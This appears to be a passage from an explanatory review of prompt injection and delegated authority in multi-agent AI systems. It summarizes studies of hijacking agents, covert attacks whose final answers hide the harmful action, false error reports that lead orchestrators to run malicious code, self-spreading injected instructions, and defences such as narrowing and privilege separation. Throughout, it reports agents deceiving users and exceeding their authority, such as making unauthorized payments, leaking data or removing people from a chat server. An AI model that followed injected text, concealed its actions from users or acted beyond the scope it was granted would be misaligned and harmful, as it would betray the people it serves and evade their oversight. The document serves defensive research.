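Sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. Suppose the invoice assistant starts a payment agent and gives it 30 payments to schedule. After the payment agent has scheduled ten, the employee notices a mistake and stops the assistant. The payment agent will schedule the other 20 unless the system stops it too. Its token may also still be valid, even if the company has cancelled the employee's.

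Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal to all its sub-agents. They also suggest time limits, in case the signal fails, and caps on how many sub-agents can run at once. A time limit reduces the damage but may not prevent it, since an agent with an hour left could easily finish the 20 payments.

A company may also withdraw a permission while an agent is working, but this has no effect if the system checked the permission only at the start of the task. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a customer-support agent keeps relying on stored authorization decisions after an attacker compromises one of its components. The attacker can then use account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request.

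Expiry dates on tokens help only partly, because a token's lifetime rarely matches the length of a task. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can remain valid after the task ends, or expire halfway through. An action that was appropriate as the first step may also be inappropriate as the fiftieth. Asking a person to reapprove the work at intervals would catch some of these cases, but people who receive too many requests tend to grant broad, lasting approval to avoid further requests.

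Checking access before every action can also leave work half finished. If the company withdraws the assistant's access after the assistant has cancelled an old payment but before it has scheduled the replacement, the supplier receives nothing. Somebody then has to find the unfinished work and complete or reverse it.

### The narrowing rule

The main theoretical remedy for lost scope is narrowing. If *A*₀ is the set of actions that the user authorizes, *A*₁ the set that the orchestrator receives and *A*₂ the set that the sub-agent receives, the rule is:

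*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀

Each set must be contained in the one before it, so the last agent can never receive authority that the user did not grant, however many hops the chain has. In the six-step path, *A*₀ contains only the authority to read the inbox, so *A*₂ cannot include the authority to make a payment.

This works only if the payment system enforces the limit. The payment agent probably has its own credential, which lets it make payments for many users. If the payment system checks only that credential, it will accept the stranger's payment regardless of what the assistant was entitled to pass on. The payment system must allow only actions that are both in *A*₂ and within the payment agent's own permissions.

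The rule also does not ensure that each agent passes on as little authority as possible. An orchestrator that hands over everything it received still satisfies *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁, and a hijacked orchestrator cannot be trusted to choose what a sub-agent needs. A separate program could make that choice, but it would have to translate a request such as "deal with this week's invoices" into exact permissions, which Surapani and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

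Even with correct enforcement, narrowing cannot prevent misuse within the scope that the user granted. Suppose the employee authorizes one payment of up to £5,000 to each of 12 suppliers, whose invoices total £18,000, and the assistant passes exactly this authority to the payment agent. The agent can pay out at most 12 × £5,000 = £60,000, which is £42,000 more than the company owes. A dishonest supplier could plant text that makes the agent pay £5,000 for a £500 invoice, and the payment would pass every permission check.

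Siu and colleagues use the term "capability misuse" for an action that an agent has permission to take but that does not serve the task. In their example, a cooking assistant looks up the medical records of a user who asked only for recipes. Removing its access to medical records would prevent this. The inflated invoice is harder to prevent, because the payment agent needs permission to pay that supplier. The employee could authorize the exact amount of each invoice, but would have to read the invoices first, which is the work the assistant was supposed to do.

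Narrowing each sub-agent's scope also does not limit what an orchestrator can learn by combining their results. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a company agent that draws on records, support tickets, messages and code changes, which together may reveal commercial secrets that none of them contains alone. An orchestrator could assign each source to a different read-only sub-agent and still piece together the secrets in its own context, without any sub-agent exceeding its scope.

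## Experiments: hijacking a single agent

The theory assumes an injection has already taken control of the model. Experiments measure how often attackers achieve this, and some count data theft separately from harmful actions.

### A public competition

In a three-week competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes across 41 scenarios, or about 3% of attempts. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the contest with help from several AI companies and government AI institutes in the UK and the US.

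In each scenario, an agent is partway through an ordinary task, and the participant writes part of what the agent reads next. For example, a user asks for a list of urgent emails, and the participant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list. In most scenarios, an attack counts as successful only if the agent also doesn't mention the harmful action in its final answer.

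Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

The total behind these percentages includes every draft that a participant tried, even those the participant never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 submitted attempts, 12.8% succeeded. A real attacker would also reuse whatever worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, success rates rose to between 2.5% (Opus 4.5) and 53% (Qwen3 VL). However, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce, advantages that an outsider usually would not have.

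Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.13% on agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% on coding agents. The published results do not separate data theft from harmful actions. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the rate was lowest for coding agents because the coding scenarios, which they took from real work sessions, looked more like the models' safety training. Coding agents can edit files and run commands, but their low rate does not mean that write access makes an agent harder to hijack.

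### Data theft and direct harm

InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark by Zhan, Liang and colleagues, separates direct harm from data theft. Direct harm takes one unauthorized action, such as a payment, while data theft requires the agent to fetch private information and then send it to the attacker. Direct harm therefore requires write access, but a read-only agent with an outbound channel can complete a theft. Meta's Rule of Two doesn't capture this difference because it groups sending data with changing it.

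Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, used 120 direct-harm cases and 128 theft cases to test an automated attack. Their program starts with disguises based on strategies from the public competition. It plants an attack, checks whether the agent obeyed, partly obeyed, detected the attack or ignored it, and has another language model rewrite the text accordingly. In the full version, the rewriting model also sees the record of earlier attempts. To find out what each part contributes, they tested five versions against the model Qwen3.5-27B:

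| Attack | Direct harm | Data fetched | Data fetched and sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0% | 15.6% | 6.3% |
| Rewriting only | 18.3% | 20.3% | 10.9% |
| Disguise only | 24.2% | 27.3% | 18.8% |
| Disguise and rewriting | 66.7% | 39.8% | 34.4% |
| Full version, with the record of attempts | 69.2% | 62.5% | 60.2% |

With the plain instruction, the agent completed 8 of the 128 thefts and none of the 120 harmful actions. With the full version, it completed 77 thefts and 83 harmful actions, so harmful actions became easier to cause than theft. A company that tested only the plain instruction could wrongly conclude that its agent would never make an unauthorized payment.

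The gap can narrow as attacks improve. The rate of direct harm was 32 percentage points higher than the rate of completed theft when the attack combined disguise and rewriting, but only 9 points higher in the full version. Chen and colleagues think the record of attempts helps most with theft because it shows the rewriting model which steps failed.

Whether thefts or harmful actions succeed more often also depends on the kind of attack. AgentVigil, an older automated method, produced more completed thefts than harmful actions on all four models that Chen and colleagues tested (58.6% against 48.3% on Qwen3.5-27B). IterInject produced more harmful actions on all four, although on two the difference was less than one percentage point. These results give no reason to think that agents are inherently better at refusing one harm than the other.

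A small test on a commercial product had the opposite result. Chen and colleagues attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a sealed environment that approved its permission requests automatically. They ran it on a MiniMax model instead of Claude. The attacks achieved all three goals that involved leaking information and two of the three that involved a temporary action, such as a network request. They only partly achieved each of the three that involved lasting changes to files. Three goals of each kind are too few to establish a pattern, and another model might behave differently in the same product.

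*Bad Memory* (2026) tests text planted in files that an agent loads as its memory. It includes a harm that neither InjecAgent category covers, which is an agent giving its user bad advice. One attack was meant to make agents use a tool without authorization, and it often worked on every model except GPT-5.2. Another was meant to make them recommend a particular card, which an agent can do without write access. GPT-5.5 recommended the attacker's choice in all ten trials.

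### Why some tests report rates near 90%

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found far higher rates than the competition did. The researchers' test system, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud computers, databases, email and files. They wrote 50 hijacking requests and planted them during 100 ordinary tasks, which gave 500 attacks for each model and agent design.

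Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average against the first design, in which the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. The average fell to 79.05% for the second design, in which the agent writes a complete plan before it starts. A plan gives the model something to compare an unexpected instruction with, but the attack success rate for DeepSeek-v3 rose from 85.8% to 87.8%.

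GrantBox also separates attacks by goal. Averaging the published figures for the four models gives:

| Attacker's goal | Step by step | Plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Steal data | 90.5% | 80.1% |
| Destroy data | 92.0% | 80.8% |
| Disrupt infrastructure | 88.6% | 74.1% |
| Tamper with the user's workspace | 93.9% | 83.6% |
| Use up resources | 83.2% | 74.6% |

Stealing and destroying data were about equally easy. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models sometimes asked for confirmation before an action they recognised as irreversible, especially when they had a plan. Tampering often meant something milder, such as mislabelling an unfinished task, and attracted less suspicion.

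Both tests included GPT-5. It followed the instructions in 90.2% of GrantBox's attacks in the step-by-step design, but took the harmful action in only about 1–3% of competition attempts, so the choice of models cannot explain the gap. Missing safeguards do not explain it either, because GrantBox added no defences and the competition's organisers had asked companies to switch off their filters.

The attacks were also very different. Zhang and colleagues generated each one from the tools the agent had, then reworded it to include a plausible reason for the request. They did not require the agent to hide what it had done. The competition's total included thousands of weak drafts. This probably explains much of the difference in success rates, but even the competition's successful attacks worked only 53% of the time on the most vulnerable model when the organisers ran them again. Nobody has run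 GrantBox's 50 requests under the competition's rules, so the rest of the difference is unexplained.

Small details of a test can greatly change an injection's measured success rate. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested the same kind of injection at different points in a task. GPT-4o-mini followed it in 12 of 20 trials when it appeared in the first tool result, in 2 of 20 when it appeared in the third, and never when it appeared in the fourth or fifth. The exact rates are uncertain with 20 trials per position, but a tester who used only one position could have reported 60% or zero, depending on the position.

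### Attacks on a live machine

Many tests use simulated tools, which may not behave like real ones. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) instead ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a rented server with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that the researchers controlled. Two of the attacker's five goals were to steal data, and the others were to turn off the server's firewall, run an untrusted program and transfer cryptocurrency. When a successful attack should have left a trace, such as a sent email or a transaction, the researchers looked for it.

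Across 169 attacks, success rates ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhao and colleagues divide the results by the route the attack took, which mattered more than the choice of model:

| Route | Attacks per model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
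| Document on the server | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Public online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 20% |

Attackers in the group chat did not have to disguise their instructions. Zhao and colleagues inspected OpenClaw's code and found that it labelled messages from anyone in a group the same way as instructions from the agent's owner, but labelled the contents of emails and files as tool results. The model therefore had little chance of telling a stranger's message in the chat from a genuine request.

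This one labelling decision accounts for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Opus 4.6. On the other routes combined, the model obeyed 3 of 154 attacks, or about 2%, compared with 10.7% overall. A company would gain more by changing how its software labels group messages, or by keeping the agent out of group chats, than by looking for a better model, though it might not realize this from the overall figure alone.

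### Attacks that the final answer does not reveal

A user who notices an unauthorized change can try to reverse it. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, therefore divide successful attacks into two kinds. An attack is overt if the agent's final answer mentions the injected action, and covert if the answer gives no sign of it. Every success is one or the other, so:

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

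They measured both on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, chat and office tools, using 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. On the model Llama-3.3-70B, two attacks had almost the same overall success rate but very different covert rates:

| Attack | All successes | Covert | Share of successes that were covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged conversation turns | 32.14% | 2.63% | 8% |
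| Lee and colleagues' attack | 32.46% | 23.81% | 73% |

To find the reason, Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks by earlier methods. They found that an agent's final answer tends to describe whatever it did last. In 71% of overt cases, the agent carried out the injected action and then stopped, so its answer described that action. In 68% of covert cases, it returned to the user's task before answering, so its answer described that task.

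The paper's own attack is designed to send the agent back to the user's task. Adding this element to the attack with forged turns raised its covert rate on Llama-3.3-70B from 2.63% to 26.34%. The models tested are fairly old, and GPT-4o judged which answers gave the attack away, although its judgements agreed well with those of human reviewers.

Newer models can hide attacks too. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed about 53% of its harmful actions with a final answer that met the requirements, which always included hiding the attack. Claude Opus 4.5 did so for about 24% of its harmful actions.

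If this kind of attack succeeded against version 2 of the invoice assistant, the employee who asked for a summary of the week's invoices would receive an accurate one, but the assistant would also have changed a supplier's bank details. The database's log would still record the change, so somebody could find it there. The shared account in version 3 would make the change harder to trace.

### Success rates and damage

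An attack success rate gives every success the same weight, so in the competition, posting a one-star review counted as much as inserting a backdoor into a program. In LivePI, the cryptocurrency transfer was a trivial 0.0001 SOL. The test shows that the agent would send money to a stranger, but an attacker could have asked for everything in the wallet.

An agent that is harder to hijack can therefore still do more damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of attacks on version 1 of the invoice assistant succeed, each revealing prices at a cost to the company of £2,000, and that 1% of attacks on version 2 succeed, each sending £20,000 to a criminal. The average loss per attack is 5% × £2,000 = £100 for version 1 and 1% × £20,000 = £200 for version 2. None of these experiments estimates the loss from a successful attack.

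### The same model with different permissions

Comparing a study of a read-only agent with a study of one that can write would mix up the effects of permissions, models and attacks. Few researchers have run the cleaner experiment, which uses the same model and attacks and changes only what the agent is allowed to do.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shaoib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks. Three small models each faced 80 attack scenarios, 240 in all, with the attacks placed in material such as support tickets and system logs. With every tool available, the agents took an unsafe action in 198 cases (82.5%). In 186 of these, the agent changed the network's configuration without approval, and in the other 12 it looked up sensitive details of the network's layout.

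Blocking the tool that changes configurations reduced the unsafe actions from 198 to 12, or 5%. All 12 were the sensitive lookups, which the block did not affect. The block also stopped all 30 legitimate changes in a separate set of tests.

The fall from 82.5% to 5% depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Only 12 of the 240 attacks sought sensitive information, and all 12 worked. If half of the attacks had been of this type and worked equally well, blocking the write tool would have left a success rate of about 50%. The block also did not make the models harder to fool, because Shayoni and colleagues applied it to choices the models had already made. The experiment therefore measures how much harm the missing permission prevented, but not whether a model would have tried another way to do it. The tools were simulated, and each test ended after one tool call.

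In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) gave a single gpt-5-mini agent, which could both read and send email, 22,899 emails that had hijacked older models. The agent obeyed 649 of them (2.83%). Using the same model, they then split the permissions between two agents. One read the emails, and the other could send email but saw only the first agent's summaries. Two of the 649 attacks still worked.

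Some of that fall may be due to chance, since an attack that works once may fail the next time. When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so chance alone is unlikely to reduce 649 successes to 2. But the design changed more than permissions, because the agent that could send email saw a summary instead of the original messages, and nobody rewrote the attacks to get through it.

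The read-only agent was still vulnerable. When it also had to write its summaries in a fixed format, no attack succeeded in sending an email, but injected content reached 63.7% of the summaries. This could harm an employee who relies on the summary, as in version 1 of the invoice assistant.

A third approach is to measure how far a successful attack could spread. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, removed tools that agents did not need for a given type of task, and mapped which of the remaining tools could pass data or credentials to one another. The share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from a single compromised tool fell from 100% to 15.9%. They calculated this from the map, so it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Removing tools could also limit errors when there is no attacker, since agents sometimes choose a more powerful tool than they need, which *When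 Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) investigates.

Restricting an agent's tools helps only if the remaining tools are as limited as they appear. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested some agents with a restricted set of tools, one of which took a network address and used it in a command. An attacker could add a second command to the address. When working as a single agent, every model tested passed the whole text to the tool, so the attacker could run commands through a tool meant only to check an address.

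## Experiments: hijacking agents through other agents

In version 4 of the invoice assistant, one agent reads emails but cannot make payments, and a second agent makes payments without ever seeing the emails. To steal money, an attacker has to get an instruction through the first agent to the second. Several research teams have measured how often such attacks work, but few also tested a single agent on the same task. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether delegation itself makes an attack easier.

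### False status reports

An orchestrator decides what to do next from what its sub-agents report, including any errors. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, exploited these reports in an attack they call control-flow hijacking, because it changes which agent acts next. It has five steps:

1. A user asks the system to open a file or web page that an attacker has written.
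2. The orchestrator gives the job to a sub-agent that can read files or browse the web.
3. The content imitates an error message, which claims that the system must run some code before it can show the rest.
4. The sub-agent reports this to the orchestrator as the result of its attempt.
5. The orchestrator, still trying to complete the user's request, tells a more powerful sub-agent to run the code.

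The sub-agent reports what it found in the attacker's text, and the orchestrator responds as it would to a real technical fault, even though the text contains no instruction to ignore the user. Triedman and colleagues describe the sub-agent as a confused deputy because it passes on the attacker's request to the orchestrator as the output of a trusted agent.

They tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. For AutoGen they tried three ways of choosing the next agent, one of which was a fixed order. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although only the first two worked with CrewAI. They ran each combination of system, model, fake error and user request ten times. An attack succeeded if the system ran a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. In the main test, the attack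 began with a malicious web page:

| System | False status report | Earlier injection methods | User asks for the malicious action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 64% | Not tested | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. With AutoGen's fixed order, the attack worked every time on GPT-4o-mini, while in MetaGPT it worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2% of attempts. The published averages for AutoGen are best read as approximate, because they are lower than the simple means of its four models' rates, and those means are between 67% and 77%.

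Models that refused an openly malicious request often carried out the same action after receiving a false error report. When the user directly asked for the action, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never completed it. After a false error report, systems using GPT-4o ran the attacker's program in 58–90% of attempts, depending on the framework.

In some runs, one agent refused and the system went ahead anyway. A coding agent in AutoGen refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it. A third agent then ran the code. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent added warnings to the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which never received the warnings and ordered the coding agent to run the code.

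The models date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current systems would perform. False errors worked far better than older injections, but the experiment tested only multi-agent systems. A single agent with both a file reader and a code tool might have been vulnerable to them too. AutoGen's fixed-order design was about as vulnerable as its other two designs, although it had no orchestrator to choose a more powerful agent.

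### The same model alone and with a peer

*The Dark Side of LLMs* tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025, in both single-agent and two-agent setups, with a document containing hidden instructions to install malware. In the single-agent setup, the agent that read the document could also run commands. In the two-agent setup, the agent that read the document could not run commands and had to ask a second agent, built on the same model, to run them.

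Of the 18 models, 15 installed the malware when working alone, and all 18 installed it when working in pairs. The three that resisted when working alone were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Llama 4 was also the only model that refused when a user typed the malicious instructions directly.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* concludes that models trust other agents more than they trust users or documents. However, the second agent also had less reason for suspicion, because it received the command without the document or persuasive text around it, and its only job was to carry out the first agent's requests. The scoring was also coarse, since a model counted as vulnerable after one successful attack in up to 18 runs. Fifteen models had already failed on their own, so only three could show any difference.

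A stronger comparison, by Wang and Mannby (2026) in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, uses newer models and commercial products. They gave the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 180 questions about invented events, with the answers in a folder of documents. They added forgeries to the folder and left the true records in place. A careful reader could spot a forgery because it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that all the genuine records had.

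An attack succeeded if the system gave the forged answer to a question that it otherwise answered correctly. Claude Code used Opus 5 as the orchestrator and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 as the sub-agent. Codex used two versions of GPT-5.6, called sol and terra. The wrong answers, out of 180, were:

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Cheaper model alone | Strong model delegates to cheaper one | Strong model delegates to its equal |
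|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, forged expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, forged expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegating to an equally strong model made almost no difference, but delegating to a cheaper one raised the error rate from under 1% to between 11% and 42%. Delegation caused no errors when the folder contained no forgeries, so the increase came mainly from letting a less careful model read the evidence. The paper's title slightly overstates this, because with several forgeries the combined system made 75 errors, compared with 136 for the cheaper model alone.

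The forgeries in the table almost never fooled the strong model when it read them itself, but other forgeries did. A forged correction notice misled Opus 5 in 31 of 180 cases when it worked alone and in 128 when it delegated to Haiku 4.5. The same kind of notice misled GPT-5.6-sol in 172 cases when it worked alone, so delegation could raise that number very little. Plain commands hidden in the documents failed in every arrangement that Wang and Mannby tested.

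The harm here is a wrong answer, which requires no write access, so delegation can make even a read-only system less reliable. If the invoice assistant had a cheaper agent read the invoices, it might accept a forged notice of new bank details that it would have questioned if it had read the notice itself.

Part of the problem may be that the sub-agent's report omits warnings. When Opus 5 read the set of several forgeries itself, it noted the missing reference line in all 180 cases. Haiku 4.5's reports mentioned such problems in only 96. The system gave the forged answer in 21 of those 96 cases (22%) and in 54 of the other 84 (64%). But with the forged expert note, a missing warning did not make errors more likely.

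The label on a message also affects whether models accept it. In a separate test by Wang and Mannby, models accepted a forged report in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when the same report arrived as a message from a peer. Zhao and colleagues' attacks through OpenClaw's group chats also depended on how the software labelled messages.

Once a false report enters the chain, a strong model further along may have no way to detect it. In a simulation, five models that combined other agents' work repeated a misled agent's error in 751 of 757 cases. When they also received the original source, they made no errors in 780 trials.

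### A six-agent system

Larger systems give attackers more ways to attack. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a system of six agents to analyse company filings. An orchestrator divided the work among agents that retrieved documents, ran calculations, analysed data, checked compliance with regulations and prepared the output. The researchers devised 14 kinds of attack and wrote 50 versions of each. They counted an attempt as successful if it made an agent act outside its role.

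Attacks through tool results, such as a poisoned document, succeeded 43% of the time. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and "cascading" attacks, which manipulate how the orchestrator coordinates the work, succeeded 28% of the time. Instructions typed by a user worked least often, at 19%. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. For each attack, Paul and Nandy reported the highest rate among the three models, so the rates for a typical model would probably be lower.

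The most successful attack between agents worked 36% of the time, but it starts from an agent that is already compromised. An outsider would have to hijack that agent first. If that first step succeeded 43% of the time and the two steps were independent, both would succeed in about 15% of attempts (0.43 × 0.36).

Paul and Nandy argue that a successful cascading attack does the most harm, because it turns one agent's failure into a failure of the whole system. A hijacked retrieval agent might return false search results, but an attacker who controls the orchestrator's decisions can send regulated work to an agent without compliance checks, corrupt the final answer, or stop the system from ending a compromised task.

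The argument is plausible, but they did not measure the damage. Given their success rates, cascading attacks would do more harm on average than attacks through tool results if each success did more than about 1.5 times as much damage (43 ÷ 28). That could easily be true of an orchestrator that directs a payment agent, but would be less likely if the sub-agents could only search public documents.

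### Instructions that spread

An injection can also include instructions to pass it on. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw, whose agents load their standing instructions from files they can edit. A trial counted as a success only if the planted text remained in these files, made the agent carry out a harmful action after a restart, and appeared in the agent's later messages to others.

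All three happened in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. The attacker could make up to three attempts in each trial, and retrying helped. With Kimi-K2.5, only 22% of first attempts succeeded, compared with 40% of trials overall.

The researchers also tracked the instructions through chains of up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when each agent recommended a malicious add-on to the next, because the add-on's text stayed the same. They averaged 3.0 hops when agents had to write out the instructions themselves. In those chains, the wording became vaguer with each hop and sounded less like an order from someone in charge.

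Two of OpenClaw's own security settings had very different effects. One blocks most or all system commands. The other runs the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment that discards changes to files when the session ends. In tests on four models, each stage of the attack succeeded at these rates:

| Stage | Neither setting | Commands blocked | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text stays in the agent's files | 79% | 75% | 0% |
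| Harmful action runs after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passes the text on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Blocking commands prevented the harmful action but hardly slowed the spread, since an agent could still edit its files and send messages. A company that checked only for harmful commands would conclude that its agents were safe while they continued to infect others. The sandbox stopped the spread by preventing agents from making lasting changes to their own instructions. This worm therefore depended on both write access and communication between agents.

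The test conditions favoured the attack because the agents used default settings and no people were watching their conversations. Zhang and colleagues expect such instructions to spread more slowly in real channels, where agents have other messages to attend to and someone may notice the odd requests.

In much smaller tests, injections hardly spread. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tried to make agents in a group chat reveal a secret. One agent did, but the other two did not repeat it. In another test, an orchestrator with sub-agents revealed nothing in five trials, but repeating the same prompt up to 15 times worked in three of five trials.

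### Agents in a live deployment

People who use agents every day may find problems that a fixed test would miss. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and gave them email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the group. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful rules disguised as holidays. When reminded to check the constitution, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the Discord server after the researcher added their names to a list of banned members. Without being asked to spread the rules, Ash shared the link with another agent and explained what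 the document was for.

Agents also resisted some attempts to spread harmful instructions. One declined to publish a message with hidden commands for other agents, and refused again when the researcher put similar commands in an image. In another case, an agent called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another, Mira, complied. After both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them. Mira then said it would stop complying with such requests.

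Communication between agents can therefore spread warnings as well as attacks. But agreement between agents is only weak evidence that they are right. The agents Doug and Mira correctly rejected a researcher's claim that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account. However, they relied on confirmation from that same account, so they would probably have rejected the claim even if it had been true.

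Shapira and colleagues present these events as case studies and give no success rates or single-agent comparison. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the difference in their behaviour may come from the models.

### Can separate permissions contain an attack?

Splitting work between agents can also improve security. If one agent reads hostile text but cannot act, and another can act but never reads that text, hijacking either one should achieve little. Cheng and Tsao's email experiment supports this, since almost no attacks worked once they had separated reading from sending.

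Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) found in *OMNI-LEAK* that the same division of labour can fail. Their orchestrator had one sub-agent that searched a staff database and another that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The search agent could open the private table only when the user had permission, so an attacker without permission could not get the numbers by asking for them.

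The attacker instead planted text in the public table. When an authorised user asked an ordinary question, the search agent read the text, fetched the private numbers and told the orchestrator to send them to an outside address. The orchestrator passed the instruction to the email agent, which sent the numbers. Both sub-agents stayed within their own permissions, though neither could have completed the theft alone.

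Naik and colleagues tested the attack on five models, with 3,000 trials per model, and counted a success only if the correct data reached the attacker's address. At least one version of the attack worked on every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Some versions worked without any knowledge of how the database was organised.

In Paul and Nandy's six-agent system, separate permissions did more to limit what a hijacked agent could do than to prevent hijacking. Giving each agent only the tools for its role stopped every attempt in the tests to use another agent's tools directly. It also cut the success rate of cascading attacks from 28% to 16% and of attacks through tool results from 43% to 34%. Attacks through messages between agents still succeeded 31% of the time. The overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2% only when the researchers combined these permissions with signed messages, filters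 between agents and monitoring for unusual traffic.

The message is the weak point in these designs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues studied this weakness in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), using CaMeL, a method for protecting a single agent. CaMeL splits the agent's work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may call. A second model processes outside text but cannot add steps to the program.

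The researchers protected an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent in this way, then planted an instruction in the database. The orchestrator and the database agent correctly treated the instruction as data. But the orchestrator copied the data into its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent then emailed private information about job applicants to an outsider.

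Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that protecting each agent separately cannot guarantee the safety of a multi-agent system if any tool returns untrusted data. They assume that agents can include a tool's output in their instructions to other agents. An agent that reads untrusted data can then put it in an instruction to its own sub-agent, or return it to its orchestrator, which can include it in its next instruction. In both cases, the attacker's text reaches a planning model as a trusted request.

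Their remedy is to divide every message into an instruction and a separate set of data. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the software blocks any instruction that contains material from a tool. They compared the designs on a multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark, with 949 attacks per model:

| Model | No protection | Each agent protected | Messages also divided |
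|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped all but about nine in 4,745 attacks on this benchmark, and those that still worked all crossed from one agent to another, as the theory predicts. It also stopped the OMNI-LEAK attack in all five trials, because the planted text could no longer make the database agent open the private table. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, which may partly explain GPT-5.5's score of zero without protection. An attacker who wrote text specifically to exploit the messages between agents might succeed more often.

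The protection makes agents less useful. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and dividing the messages reduced it by another 3.2 points. The losses were smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Dividing messages into instructions and data also does not ensure that the data is true. In version 4 of the invoice assistant, the instruction might be to pay a supplier using the bank details in the accompanying data. A stranger's email could no longer make the payment agent take an extra step, but it could still supply a false account number for the payment the employee requested. CaMeL can enforce additional rules on what data a tool may accept, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without such rules.

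## Experiments: mistakes made without an attacker

Agents also make mistakes when none of the documents they read was written to deceive them. Suppose an American supplier writes the due date 11 May as 05/11, and the invoice assistant reads it as 5 November. In version 1, only the summary is wrong, and the employee can ignore it. In version 2, the assistant schedules the payment for November, and staff may later use that date to forecast how much cash the company will have.

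In version 3, the same mistake can also affect records that the employee is not allowed to edit, and the log does not show who made it. In version 4, the assistant tells the payment agent to pay on 5 November. The payment agent never receives the invoice, so it cannot detect that the date is ambiguous.

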